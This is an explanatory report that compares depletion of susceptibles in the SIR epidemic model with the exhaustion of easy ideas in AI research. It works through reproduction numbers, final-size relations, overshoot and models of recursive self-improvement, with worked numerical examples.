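# Depletion of susceptibles in epidemics as a model of exhausting easy AI research ideas

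## What is being compared, and what do the two reproduction numbers measure?

Epidemiologists use "depletion of susceptibles" to describe how an epidemic slows itself down. Each infection removes one person from the pool of people who can still catch the disease, so infectious people meet fewer people they can infect. In their primer *Herd immunity*, Ashby and Best describe this depletion as what limits an infection's spread while immunity builds up in a population.

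Research might work in a similar way. Suppose a field has some easy ideas and some hard ones. Once researchers have found an easy idea, nobody can find it again, and the next improvement has to come from the ideas that remain. AI research may also reinforce itself as an epidemic does. Infected people infect others, and AI systems that are good at research can help build better AI systems.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do research that makes better AI systems, which then do the research. Burtsev (2026) notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that AI agents are beginning to write code, propose experiments and analyse results in the process that produces their successors. Human researchers can remain part of the loop. Such research can raise software efficiency, which is how much AI capability a given amount of computing yields. A better algorithm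 raises software efficiency even without new chips.

If easy AI improvements run out as susceptible people do in an epidemic, a loop that begins by accelerating could slow down without anyone intervening. Burtsev's model allows for this and has its own reproduction number, R_AI, which is the strength of the feedback from better AI divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When R_AI is above one, small gains compound from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below one, they fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) derives a closely related condition from economics. Burtsev derives his threshold from the mathematics of delayed feedback rather than epidemiology, so we need to check how much R_AI has in common with the epidemiological reproduction numbers. There are two of these, R0 and Re, and only Re accounts for the depletion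 of susceptible people.

### The SIR model

The simplest way to define both reproduction numbers is with the SIR model, which sorts a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. The model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). Two common explanations at the time for why an epidemic ends were that no susceptible people were left, or that the germ had lost its virulence. Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end without either happening. According to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*, their model was neglected for decades until Anderson and May brought it back to prominence in 1979.

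Let s, i and z be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered (z is Kermack and McKendrick's letter, and it includes the dead). The model needs two constants. The transmission rate b is the number of people per day whom one infectious person would infect if everybody they met were susceptible. The recovery rate c is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day, which makes the average infectious period 1/c days. Then:

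$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -b\,s\,i \qquad\quad \frac{di}{dt} = b\,s\,i - c\,i \qquad\quad \frac{dz}{dt} = c\,i$$

The product s times i appears because each infection requires a susceptible person and an infectious one. Only a share s of an infectious person's contacts can still catch the disease. Infection moves people from the susceptible group to the infectious group, and recovery moves them to the recovered group.

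Nearly everything in this section follows from the middle equation. Taking out the common factor gives

$$\frac{di}{dt} = c\,i\left(\frac{b}{c}\,s - 1\right)$$

so the number of infectious people grows when (b/c) × s is above one and shrinks when it is below one. The ratio b/c is the basic reproduction number, R0: an infectious person infects b people a day for an average of 1/c days, provided everybody is susceptible. Multiplying by s corrects for those who are not, and gives the effective reproduction number, Re = R0 × s. This is the average number of people one case infects at a given moment.

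Infections peak when Re equals one, that is, when s = 1/R0. Kermack and McKendrick explain the peak by noting that below this level of susceptibility, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to pass the disease on.

The herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0, is the immune share of the population at which Re equals one. People who are currently ill count as immune here, since they cannot catch the disease again. Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, credit the result to Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and illustrate it with a disease whose R0 is 4. When everybody is susceptible, one case leads to four, and those four lead to sixteen. When three quarters of the population are immune, three of the four people each patient would have infected are immune, so one case leads to only one more.

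### A town of 10,000

In this example, one person brings a disease with R0 = 2 into a town of 10,000 people. Patients stay infectious for ten days on average, so c is 0.1 per day and b is 0.2. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the equations above.

| People still susceptible | Re | People infectious | New infections per day | Recoveries per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 1.5 | 1,062 | 159 | 106 |
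| 5,000 | 1.0 | 1,535 | 153 | 153 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1,419 | 114 | 142 |

The threshold is 1 − 1/2 of the town, or 5,000 people, and the epidemic peaks when it has infected that many. New infections per day are a little lower at the peak than in the first row, even though many more people are infectious by then, because each of them finds fewer people to infect. The epidemic continues past the threshold because 1,535 people are still infectious when the town reaches it.

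b and c stay the same throughout the table because the germ has not weakened and nobody has changed their habits. R0 is therefore 2 in every row, and Re falls from 2 to 0.8 only because s falls.

### What R0 counts

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990), in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*, give the standard definition of R0 as the expected number of secondary cases that a typical infected individual produces, over the whole infectious period, in a completely susceptible population. A disease can invade if R0 is above one but not if it is below one. They prefer "ratio" to the once-common "rate" because R0 is measured in cases per case and has no unit of time.

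A reproduction number measures whether a process amplifies itself, but on its own it doesn't determine how fast. Halving the infectious period in the town above and doubling the daily transmission leaves R0 at 2, and the peak still comes at 5,000 susceptibles with 1,535 people infectious. But the early doubling time drops from about seven days to about three and a half (own arithmetic; the early growth rate is b − c). Similarly, in the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more researchers or more computing speed up AI progress without changing R_AI.

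The word "typical" in the definition also needs care. In an invented example of a disease that passes between mosquitoes and people, each infected mosquito infects nine people and each infected person infects one mosquito. Diekmann and colleagues use the long-run average growth factor per generation, which here is the square root of nine times one, or three.

### What moves R0 and what moves Re

R0 depends on the setting as well as the disease. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that it is not a biological constant, because it depends partly on how often people meet. Crowding, social organisation and season can all affect it. They also correct the common mistake of saying that vaccination lowers R0. It lowers Re instead, because R0 is defined for a population in which everybody is susceptible. If the town had vaccinated 5,000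 people with a perfect vaccine before the first case arrived, R0 would still be 2, and Re would have been 1 from the first day.

Re can also fall without depletion. If people stay at home, b falls and lowers Re, even if the number of susceptible people stays the same. Re rises again once they go out. For this reason, *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*, written about the COVID-19 pandemic, reserves "herd immunity" for the case where Re drops below one without people having to reduce their contacts. A falling reproduction number is weak evidence of depletion unless we know how b and c changed over the same period. The same caution would apply to a slowdown in AI research.

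### Real diseases

The table's R0 range for measles, 12–18, is the one textbooks and health agencies usually give. The values for whooping cough come from *Routine DTP Vaccination Coverage and Herd Immunity Against Pertussis in 2024*. Live Science's *This One Number Shows Why Measles Spreads Like Wildfire* attributes the range for polio, smallpox and rubella to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The figure for the Delta variant of COVID-19 comes from *Emulation of epidemics via Bluetooth-based virtual safe virus spread*, an experiment in which harmless virtual "strands" passed between participants. The thresholds for measles and for the group of polio, smallpox and rubella are this report's own calculations, using 1 − 1/R0.

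| Disease | R0 | Herd-immunity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Measles (usual range) | 12–18 | 92–94% |
| Whooping cough | 10–18 | 90–94% |
| Polio, smallpox, rubella | 5–7 | 80–86% |
| COVID-19, Delta variant | about 5.1 | about 80% |

The measles range in the table is less certain than it looks. Delamater and colleagues trace the usual 12–18 to data from the United States in 1912–1928 and from England and Wales in 1944–1979. Guerra and colleagues (2017), in *The basic reproduction number (R0) of measles*, searched the literature for rigorous estimates and kept 58 from 18 studies, which varied more widely than 12–18. Papers that cite this review give different ranges for the estimates. Delamater and colleagues report "feasible" values from 3.7 to 203.3, while a later paper reports values from 1.43 to 770. The narrower range may leave out estimates that the reviewers thought implausible.

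That later paper, by Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), is *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*. They fitted the same transmission model to each of 172 surveys of measles antibodies from 57 countries. Their estimates of the basic reproduction number ranged from 0.93 to 147. Only 22 of the 172 fell between 12 and 18, and three quarters were below 12.

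Some of that spread is probably an artefact. The six surveys with an R0 below one came from places close to eliminating measles, where vaccine coverage was high. Measles could not have kept circulating there before the vaccine if its R0 had really been below one, so the low estimates are probably due, at least in part, to immunity rather than low transmissibility. Other differences may be real. R0 tended to be somewhat higher where households were larger and lower where the Human Development Index was higher, but both correlations were weak. Fu and colleagues found no significant link with population density.

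Estimates of R0 also depend on the choice of model and the assumed level of immunity. *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* estimates R0 for a 2025 outbreak. An SIR model gave about 30, and a version with an extra stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious gave about 75. Under the SIR model, assuming that 92% of people were already immune lowered the estimate to about 20, and assuming 98% raised it to about 83. Estimating R0 from an outbreak requires dividing the effective reproduction number by the susceptible share, so when that share is a few per cent, a small error in it causes a large error in R0. Anyone estimating a reproduction number for AI research while allowing for the ideas already used up would have to divide by the share of ideas remaining, which is much less clearly defined.

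Uncertainty about the R0 of measles changes the herd immunity threshold relatively little. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* puts the threshold at 83.3% for an R0 of 6 and 98.3% for an R0 of 60, so a tenfold change in R0 moves it by 15 points. The threshold is far more sensitive when R0 is near one, where going from 1.2 to 1.5 doubles it from 17% to 33% (own arithmetic). If the feedback in AI research is only slightly above one, the share of the stock of ideas it uses up before stalling would depend heavily on a number that nobody can measure well.

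### What the model assumes

The SIR model assumes that people mix at random, that everyone is equally susceptible and equally infectious, that one infection gives lasting immunity, and that nobody enters or leaves the population. Kermack and McKendrick defended the last assumption because an epidemic is short compared with a human life, but it fails over longer periods. Fine and colleagues explain the regular return of measles and other childhood infections before vaccination by the build-up of new susceptible people. Kermack and McKendrick thought that arrivals from outside could push a population back above its threshold in the same way. The number of susceptible people also grows when immunity wears off.

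The herd immunity threshold is calculated as if people mixed at random. But parents who refuse vaccines tend to know one another, and their children can form a group in which an outbreak takes hold even though the wider population is above the threshold. Differences in exposure also matter, because an epidemic infects the most exposed people faster than the least exposed. For such reasons, Fine and colleagues warn vaccination managers against relying on target thresholds, and remark that models are "just tautologies of their assumptions".

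Kermack and McKendrick had a similar attitude to their own model. They compared its curve with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. They assumed, among other things, that human plague reflected plague in rats, that all the rats were equally susceptible, and that fleas were plentiful enough for the disease to spread as if by contact. They wrote that none of this was strictly true and that nobody should read the actual values of the constants off the fit. The curve still roughly followed the deaths. That is mild support at best for depletion as the cause in Bombay, because a change in the season or in the fleas could also have produced a rise and fall of about that shape.

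## Why does an epidemic end with some people never infected?

In the town of 10,000, the epidemic continues past the last row of the earlier table, where 4,000 people are still susceptible. It ends when about 2,030 are left, and those people never catch the disease. In Kermack and McKendrick's model, if everyone starts out susceptible, the share never infected depends only on R0.

### Deriving the final size

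Infections lower the susceptible share s at the rate b × s × i, and recoveries raise the recovered share z at the rate c × i. Dividing the equation for s by the equation for z gives

$$\frac{ds}{dz} = \frac{-b\,s\,i}{c\,i} = -R_0\,s$$

The infectious share i cancels, and so does time. What remains is a relation between how many people have recovered and how many are still susceptible, and it is the same for a fast epidemic as for a slow one. Moving s to the left and integrating from the start (s = 1, z = 0) to the end gives

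$$\int_{1}^{s_{end}} \frac{ds}{s} = -R_0 \int_{0}^{z_{end}} dz \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln s_{end} = -R_0\,z_{end}$$

At the end nobody is infectious, so everyone is either susceptible or recovered, and the recovered share is 1 − s. Therefore

$$\ln s_{end} = -R_0\,(1 - s_{end})$$

This is the final-size relation. If Z stands for the final size, the share of the population infected by the time the epidemic is over, the same relation reads

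$$Z = 1 - e^{-R_0 Z}$$

We still need to show that the infectious share, i, goes to zero. *Generality of the Final Size Formula for an Epidemic* (Ma and Earn, 2006) gives a short proof. The sum s + i falls at the rate c × i as long as anybody is infectious. The sum cannot fall below zero, so its rate of decline must go to zero, and so must i.

Z appears on both sides of the relation, so we have to solve it numerically. Zero is always a solution, and it describes a disease that never spreads. When R0 is above one, there is also a positive solution. We can find it by guessing a value for Z, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. For R0 = 2, a first guess of 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, 0.807 and 0.801, and the values settle at 0.797 (own arithmetic).

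### Who escapes, and why

The relation can also be explained without calculus, as in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*. In the town, 7,968 people catch the disease, and each makes an average of two contacts that would infect a susceptible person. That comes to about 15,940 such contacts among 10,000 people, or 1.59 per person. The contacts fall at random, so some people receive several and some receive none. The chance of receiving none is e to the power −1.59, or 20%, which matches the share of people who never catch the disease.

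About 3,240 people in the town receive exactly one of these contacts and about 4,730 receive two or more (own arithmetic). Only the first contact infects a person, because after that they are ill or immune. Half of all the contacts in this epidemic therefore cause no new infection.

The average number of such contacts per person, R0 × Z, is the total infection pressure over the whole epidemic. The chance of escaping infection falls exponentially as this pressure rises. A pressure of one leaves 37% of people uninfected, two leaves 14%, and three leaves 5%. Each extra unit infects the same fraction of those who remain, so no finite pressure brings the expected number of uninfected people to zero.

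Miller (2012), in *A note on the derivation of epidemic final sizes*, made this kind of argument rigorous under very weak assumptions, without using the differential equations. He suspected that other researchers had mostly avoided the argument because it looked less rigorous.

### The role of recovery

People recover, so each infectious person makes only R0 contacts on average before they stop spreading the disease. The total infection pressure on each person therefore cannot exceed R0, even if everybody catches the disease, and the model always leaves a share of at least e^(−R0) uninfected.

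Suppose instead that nobody in the town recovered or died, and that the transmission rate stayed at 0.2 per day. Each infected person would stay infectious indefinitely, so the risk to anyone still susceptible would keep rising. About 99% of the town would have caught the disease by day 69 and all but one person by day 92 (own arithmetic), and the last person would catch it eventually.

Depletion is as necessary as recovery, because without it Re would stay at 2 and the number of cases would keep growing. With both, the epidemic runs out of infectious people before it runs out of susceptible ones. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether research has anything like recovery.

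The share of people who escape infection depends heavily on R0. With an R0 of 15, in the usual range for measles, the model leaves about three people in ten million uninfected (own arithmetic), so nobody in a town of 10,000 would escape.

### Overshoot

The final size of an epidemic, meaning the share of people ever infected, is larger than the herd-immunity threshold. The difference is called the overshoot. I calculated the values below from the final-size relation, assuming everyone starts out susceptible, and used unrounded figures for the overshoot.

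| R0 | Herd-immunity threshold | Final size | Overshoot | Share of all infections that come after the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 15% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% | 29% |

Overshoot happens because the number of infectious people peaks when the population reaches the threshold. In the town, the 1,535 people infectious at that point and everyone infected after them cause another 2,968 infections, an average of about 0.66 each (own arithmetic). By the end, Re is about 0.41, so a newly infected visitor would be very unlikely to start a second epidemic.

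When R0 is only a little above one, the overshoot is nearly as large as the herd immunity threshold, so the epidemic infects almost twice as many people as herd immunity requires. The final size is also most sensitive to R0 in this range. Raising R0 from 1.2 to 1.5 increases it from 31% to 58% of the population, while raising R0 from 2 to 3 increases it only from 80% to 94%.

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that the overshoot can never exceed 29.84% of the population. The overshoot equals the susceptible share at the peak minus the susceptible share at the end, which is 1/R0 − s. The final-size relation lets us write R0 in terms of the final s, so that the overshoot depends on only one unknown:

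$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{s_{end} - 1}{\ln s_{end}} - s_{end}$$

Setting the derivative of the overshoot to zero gives a maximum at a final susceptible share of 0.1664, which corresponds to an R0 of 2.151 and about five in six people infected. Overshoot is largest at a middling R0 because raising R0 increases total infections, but a very contagious disease infects most people before the peak and leaves few to infect afterwards.

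Nguyen and colleagues compared the result with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, which they treated as almost unmitigated. They estimated R0 at about 2.3 from the early spread, which predicts an overshoot of about 29%. Antibody data suggested that 36% of the city had been infected when the reproduction number first fell to one, and that another 30% caught the virus by mid-August. They concluded that a simple SIR model can approximate the wave.

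This supports the model less than it seems to, because the model predicts the overshoot correctly but not the two figures it is calculated from. With an R0 of 2.3, the epidemic should have peaked when 57% of the city had been infected, not 36%, and the final size should have been 86%, not 66% (own arithmetic). An R0 of about 1.56 would fit better, since it gives a threshold of 36%, a final size of 62% and an overshoot of 26%. Perhaps people in Manaus reduced their contacts between March and April, or some of them were much more exposed than others. Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis rudimentary, and they had to choose the end date of the wave themselves because the reproduction number stayed near one for months.

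### Avoiding the overshoot

More people can escape infection if the epidemic grows more slowly. *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues, 2024) studies how strong a temporary measure that lowers the reproduction number should be to minimise the final size. The best measure eliminates the overshoot and avoids a second wave.

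Suppose everyone in the town cuts their contacts by 31% from the first day until the disease is gone. The reproduction number starts at 1.39 instead of 2, and the final-size relation gives 5,000 infections. When contacts return to normal, half the town is immune, Re is one, and a new case cannot start another epidemic. The town has avoided 2,968 infections without a vaccine.

A stricter measure does worse. If people cut their contacts by 40%, the first wave infects only about 3,140 of them. But Re is 1.37 once they go back to normal, so if the disease returns, a second wave brings the total to about 6,490 (own arithmetic for both cases).

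People may also cut their contacts without being told to. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) adds protective behaviour to the SIR model and finds that, in the limit of a very strong response, the epidemic stops at the threshold with no overshoot.

Vaccinating some people before an epidemic prevents more infections than the number of doses given. If 3,000 people in the town receive a perfect vaccine before the first case, the epidemic infects about 3,580 of the remaining 7,000. Without vaccination it infects 7,968 people, so the 3,000 doses prevent about 4,390 infections (own arithmetic from Ma and Earn's version of the formula for a partly immune population). Nguyen and colleagues found that their bound on the overshoot held in all the vaccination models they examined.

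### How general is the formula?

The SIR model is crude, but its final-size formula also holds for many more realistic models. Ma and Earn prove that the formula is unchanged if people go through a delay before becoming infectious, if the illness has several stages, or if the length of each stage varies from person to person in any way. It also holds if people live in separate cities, as long as people in each city have about the same number of contacts.

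Superspreaders don't change how many people escape infection either, as long as they differ from others only once they are ill, for example because they carry more virus. The total infection pressure is the same whether each of 1,000 people infects two others or 100 of them infect twenty each and the rest infect nobody.

In all of these cases, the chance that one person would transmit the disease to another does not depend on when the first person became infected. *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread* (2016) states this condition in general form. When it holds, we can add up the infection pressure without knowing the order of events.

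The condition fails when behaviour changes during the epidemic. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* gives the example of people who become careful once they see many cases around them, so that someone who fell ill early is more likely to pass the disease on than someone who fell ill near the peak. Ma and Earn say the standard formula may be a poor approximation in such cases. When authorities impose lasting control measures, Ma and Earn recommend using the reproduction number calculated after the measures are in place. Small seasonal changes in transmission matter much less.

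Differences in how easily people catch the disease also change how many are never infected. Ma and Earn point to "core groups" in sexually transmitted diseases, whose members have many more partners than average and so are more likely to catch an infection and to pass it on. Contact patterns that vary with age have a similar effect, though Ma and Earn doubt that anyone could measure them well enough to improve on the simple estimate.

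The direction of the error depends on which average we hold equal when comparing populations. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the final size of the epidemic is largest when everybody is equally susceptible. But according to the same paper, the result can reverse if we instead match the average exposure needed to infect someone.

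The formula describes only outbreaks that take off. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) states this assumption explicitly, because an outbreak that starts from one person can end by chance. In the town, the first patient has a one-in-three chance of recovering before infecting anybody. Some longer chains of infection also die out, so the disease disappears early about half the time (own arithmetic, treating each infection and recovery as a random event). When an outbreak does take off, its final size still varies around the value the formula gives.

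The formula also assumes, as the SIR model does, that no new susceptible people appear. If they do, the disease may remain in the population permanently. The epidemic then has no final size, and the formula can at most estimate the size of the first major wave.

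## What in AI research would play the part of the susceptible people?

The improvements to AI that nobody has found yet are the closest counterpart to susceptible people. The table matches each part of the SIR model with its closest counterpart in AI research. "Exact" means that the same equation holds if researchers search a fixed pool of ideas at random.

| In an epidemic | In AI research | Match |
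|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people | Ideas nobody has found yet | Exact |
| Total time people have spent infectious | Cumulative effort | Exact |
| Infectious people | Working researchers, or AI copies that do research | Loose |
| An infection | A discovery | Loose |
| Recovery | None, unless researchers or their funders stop | Missing |
| Effective reproduction number (Re) | The effect of one improvement on the next | Loose |
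| Final size | None while effort continues | Missing |

### Random search

Suppose a field has a fixed pool of ideas, all equally hard to find. Each unit of effort, say one researcher working for one month, has the same small chance h of turning up any given idea. Let u be the share of ideas still unfound, and let E be cumulative effort, which is all the research work spent on the problem so far. Then

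$$\frac{du}{dE} = -h\,u \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = e^{-hE}$$

The SIR equation for susceptible people has the same form, and if everyone starts out susceptible, it integrates to

$$s = e^{-b\int i\,dt}$$

The integral is the total time people have spent infectious, divided by the population size, and it corresponds to cumulative research effort. The chance that an idea is still undiscovered depends on cumulative effort in the same way that a person's chance of still being uninfected depends on this integral.

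This law already implies diminishing returns. If a certain amount of effort finds half of the ideas, the same amount again finds only half of the rest. Finding 99% takes about 6.6 times as much effort as finding half (own arithmetic). *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses the same exponential for human researchers, with ideas as apples on a tree.

The model's weak point is its assumption that people search at random. In the town of 10,000, half of all infectious contacts fell on people who had already caught the disease, and a random searcher similarly wastes effort finding known ideas again. Real researchers can avoid some of this by reading the literature. If they never searched the same place twice, they would find every idea with the same amount of searching that leaves 37% unfound under random search (own arithmetic). Their returns would also stay constant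 until the last idea, so we could not infer from a steady flow of discoveries how many remained. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, but think it unclear whether this would change their conclusions much. Real research probably lies somewhere between random search and search without repeats.

### What a discovery adds to the workforce

An infection turns one susceptible person into an infectious one. A discovery removes one idea from the pool, but what it adds to the research workforce varies. Cunningham and Shetty sort existing models of AI research into two groups. In one, discoveries make human researchers faster, usually by automating some of their tasks. In the other, AI can already do the researchers' work, and discoveries make it cheaper to run, so a company can afford more of it.

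In the second case, the workforce could become very large. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking per researcher replaced (own arithmetic), although the company would still need computing power to run its experiments.

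Discoveries of this kind also increase the AI workforce by a percentage, whereas an infection adds one infectious person however many there are already. If an improvement cuts the cost of running AI researchers by about 1%, a company with 100 copies can run about one more, and a company with 100,000 copies can run about 1,000 more. While plenty of ideas remain, a workforce that gains one member per discovery grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If every discovery adds 1% instead, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (own arithmetic). This is one reason why "above one" and "below one" don't mean the same thing in the two fields.

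### Nobody recovers

Nothing in AI research resembles the constant rate c at which patients recover. An improved algorithm keeps working, and a company that retires an AI model can build the next one with the same improvements. It can also replace a researcher who leaves. Some removal does occur, because some tricks become useless when the systems they improved go out of use. Without a constant recovery rate, R0 = b/c has no finite value.

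An older model of scientific fields lets us test how much this matters, because in it the scientists can leave. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a review, describes a research problem made up of N subproblems, each worth one paper. Three constants govern it (the letters here differ from the review's, to avoid a clash with b and c):

- p is the chance that one scientist solves a given open subproblem in a year.
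- k is the number of new scientists each paper attracts.
- q is the share of scientists who leave the field each year.

The model turns out to follow the final-size relation from the previous section (own derivation, for small p and few founding scientists). Each year of one scientist's work multiplies the unsolved share by 1 − p, so after W scientist-years in total the unsolved share is about e^(−pW). If the field ends with a share Z of its subproblems solved, it has published ZN papers. Those papers attracted kZN scientists, who stayed 1/q years each on average, so W = kZN/q. Therefore

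$$1 - Z = e^{-R_0 Z} \qquad\text{with}\qquad R_0 = \frac{k\,p\,N}{q}$$

Here R0 is the number of further papers that one paper leads to while nearly all the subproblems are unsolved. That paper attracts k scientists, and each of them solves pN subproblems a year for 1/q years.

In this example, a field has 10,000 subproblems and ten founding scientists. Each scientist solves about one subproblem a year at first, and each resulting paper attracts one new scientist. If half the scientists leave every year, R0 is 2. The table compares this field with one that nobody leaves (own arithmetic, rounded).

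| Year | Solved, half leave each year | Scientists | Solved, nobody leaves | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 70 | 1,310 | 840 |
| 20 | 2,330 | 610 | 9,950 | 9,880 |
| 30 | 6,860 | 790 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| 40 | 7,890 | 95 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| 60 | 7,970 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

When scientists leave, the field dies out with about 2,025 subproblems unsolved, almost the same as the 2,030 people who escape the disease in the town. When nobody leaves, the scientists solve everything by about year 24. Even if the ten founders attracted no recruits, they would solve half the subproblems in about 690 years and 99% in about 4,600 if they kept working. With steady effort, the number solved keeps approaching the total instead of stopping at a final size.

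AI research looks more like the field that nobody leaves, because improvements last and AI copies don't change careers. Every idea that somebody could find would then eventually be found, unless the effort stopped.

### Stopping because it no longer pays

Cunningham and Shetty think it reasonable to assume that AI companies will keep spending on AI agents to improve their algorithms until the returns are low. We can add this rule to the field in which nobody leaves. Suppose each solved subproblem is worth twice a scientist's yearly cost, and a scientist solves one a year at the start. Once half the subproblems are solved, a scientist solves one every two years and only breaks even. A company paying for the work would stop there, with 5,000 subproblems unsolved (own arithmetic).

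If the first unit of effort returns m times its cost, the company stops when 1/m of the ideas are left. This has the same form as 1/R0, the susceptible share at which an epidemic peaks. An epidemic overshoots that point, but a company can stop spending at once.

People who escape an epidemic are unlikely to face a second one, but a company can return to the ideas it left behind. If the cost of research halves, the company in this example resumes work until only 2,500 subproblems remain. Cheaper AI researchers could have this effect, so a field that seems exhausted may not be once research costs less.

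The rule leaves out some reasons a real company might search for longer. An improvement that speeds up later research is worth more than it earns directly, and the company may fear that a competitor will find the remaining ideas first.

### Two meanings of "below one"

When Re is below one, an epidemic dies out. If Re stays at 0.5, 100 cases lead to 50, then 25, and so on, for about 100 more cases in total.

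For research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different number with the same threshold of one. This number is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic improvement rises when software efficiency rises by 1%, counting all the feedback between them and holding outside inputs such as human labour fixed. If it is below one, the growth rate falls as software efficiency rises. Cunningham and his co-authors call this "fizzling out", although progress continues.

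If the elasticity is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one year, the next three take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years. After ten years software is about 26 times as efficient as at the start, and after a hundred years about 1,800 times (own arithmetic). The amount added each year grows, but it is a shrinking share of the total. This assumes that the elasticity stays at 0.5 and that efficiency does not reach a limit.

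The two numbers also differ at one and above it:

| | Re in an epidemic | Elasticity in research |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Cases fall towards zero | Each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Exactly one | Cases stay level | Every doubling takes the same time |
| Above one | Cases double at regular intervals until susceptible people become scarce | Each doubling takes less time than the last |

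Exponential growth, which in an epidemic needs an Re above one, is therefore the borderline case in research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* explains that a system can feed its outputs back into its inputs without accelerating, because acceleration requires each doubling of inputs to take less time than the one before, even though there is twice as much to double.

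When the elasticity is above one, the research equation can produce growth to infinity in finite time, which the SIR model cannot. With a constant elasticity of 1.5 and a first doubling of one year, all later doublings would fit into the next two and a half years (own arithmetic). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth. Its definition of self-sustaining acceleration is weaker and need only hold at one moment, because the elasticity can change as AI improves.

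Burtsev's R_AI is closer in meaning to Re. When R_AI is below one, the extra progress that follows from one additional improvement fades, but the underlying progress continues because, in his model, it has a source outside the feedback loop. Similarly, travellers can keep bringing a disease into a country where Re is below one. If ten infected travellers arrive every week and each case infects an average of half a person a week later, the country settles at 20 new cases a week, half of them among travellers (own arithmetic). Human researchers would play the part of the travellers, since they keep finding ideas whatever AI contributes.

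Feedback can matter a great deal even when R_AI stays below one. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI never reaches one, but feedback still brings his threshold for artificial general intelligence about 2.7 years earlier and his threshold for superintelligence about 22 years earlier than without feedback. He chose the parameters for illustration and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

R_AI also avoids the problem of the missing recovery rate. Its denominator is the rate at which further progress becomes harder, so the ratio is finite even if no improvement ever stops working. In an epidemic, depletion lowers Re by shrinking s, while recovery continues at a constant rate. In Burtsev's ratio, the increasing difficulty in the denominator takes the place of both depletion and recovery.

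### When the scientists are the susceptible people

Epidemic models of science are much older than the debate about AI, and in most of them "susceptible" has a different meaning. Goffman and Newill, who began publishing on the subject in *Nature* in 1964, argued in *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967) that epidemic theory applies to any process in which information passes through a population. As *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* describes their model, the susceptible people are scientists in a field who have not taken up a particular topic, and the infectious ones are those who write about it. Papers carry the idea from one scientist to another, as mosquitoes carry malaria. Such an epidemic slows when few scientists remain who might still take up the topic, so the slowdown doesn't show how many discoveries are left to make.

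Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, tested models of this kind on the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings of particle interactions that physicists use to organise long calculations. They went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union and counted the authors who used the diagrams, covering 1949–1954 for the first two countries and 1952–1959 for the Soviet Union. They then fitted several epidemic models to each country's growth curve.

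A version of the SIR model with a steady supply of newcomers gave a best-fit R0 of about 12 for the United States, 50 for Japan and 6 for the Soviet Union. Adding a period of learning between meeting the diagrams and publishing with them raised the estimates to about 38, 150 and 53. Japan came out highest both times, which fits the history, since Japanese physicists had set up new institutions to share information. But the values are unreliable, because the Soviet figure grew ninefold between two reasonable models.

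Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the high numbers mainly to how long adopters can keep teaching the method, rather than to rapid transmission. They note the "inadequacy (or irrelevance) of the recovered state", because people seldom forget a useful idea and have no immune system to clear it. Recovery therefore fits poorly whether the ideas or the scientists are the susceptibles.

They also found no levelling off in any of the three countries, because new graduate students kept arriving. Over 80% of the early adopters were students or postdoctoral researchers when they began to use the diagrams, and most older physicists did not retrain. Even if every physicist had adopted the method, physics would not have run out of ideas, because the diagrams made possible many calculations that had been too difficult before. Similarly, a technique that every AI company already uses has no one left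 to reach, but that has little bearing on how many other techniques remain to be found.

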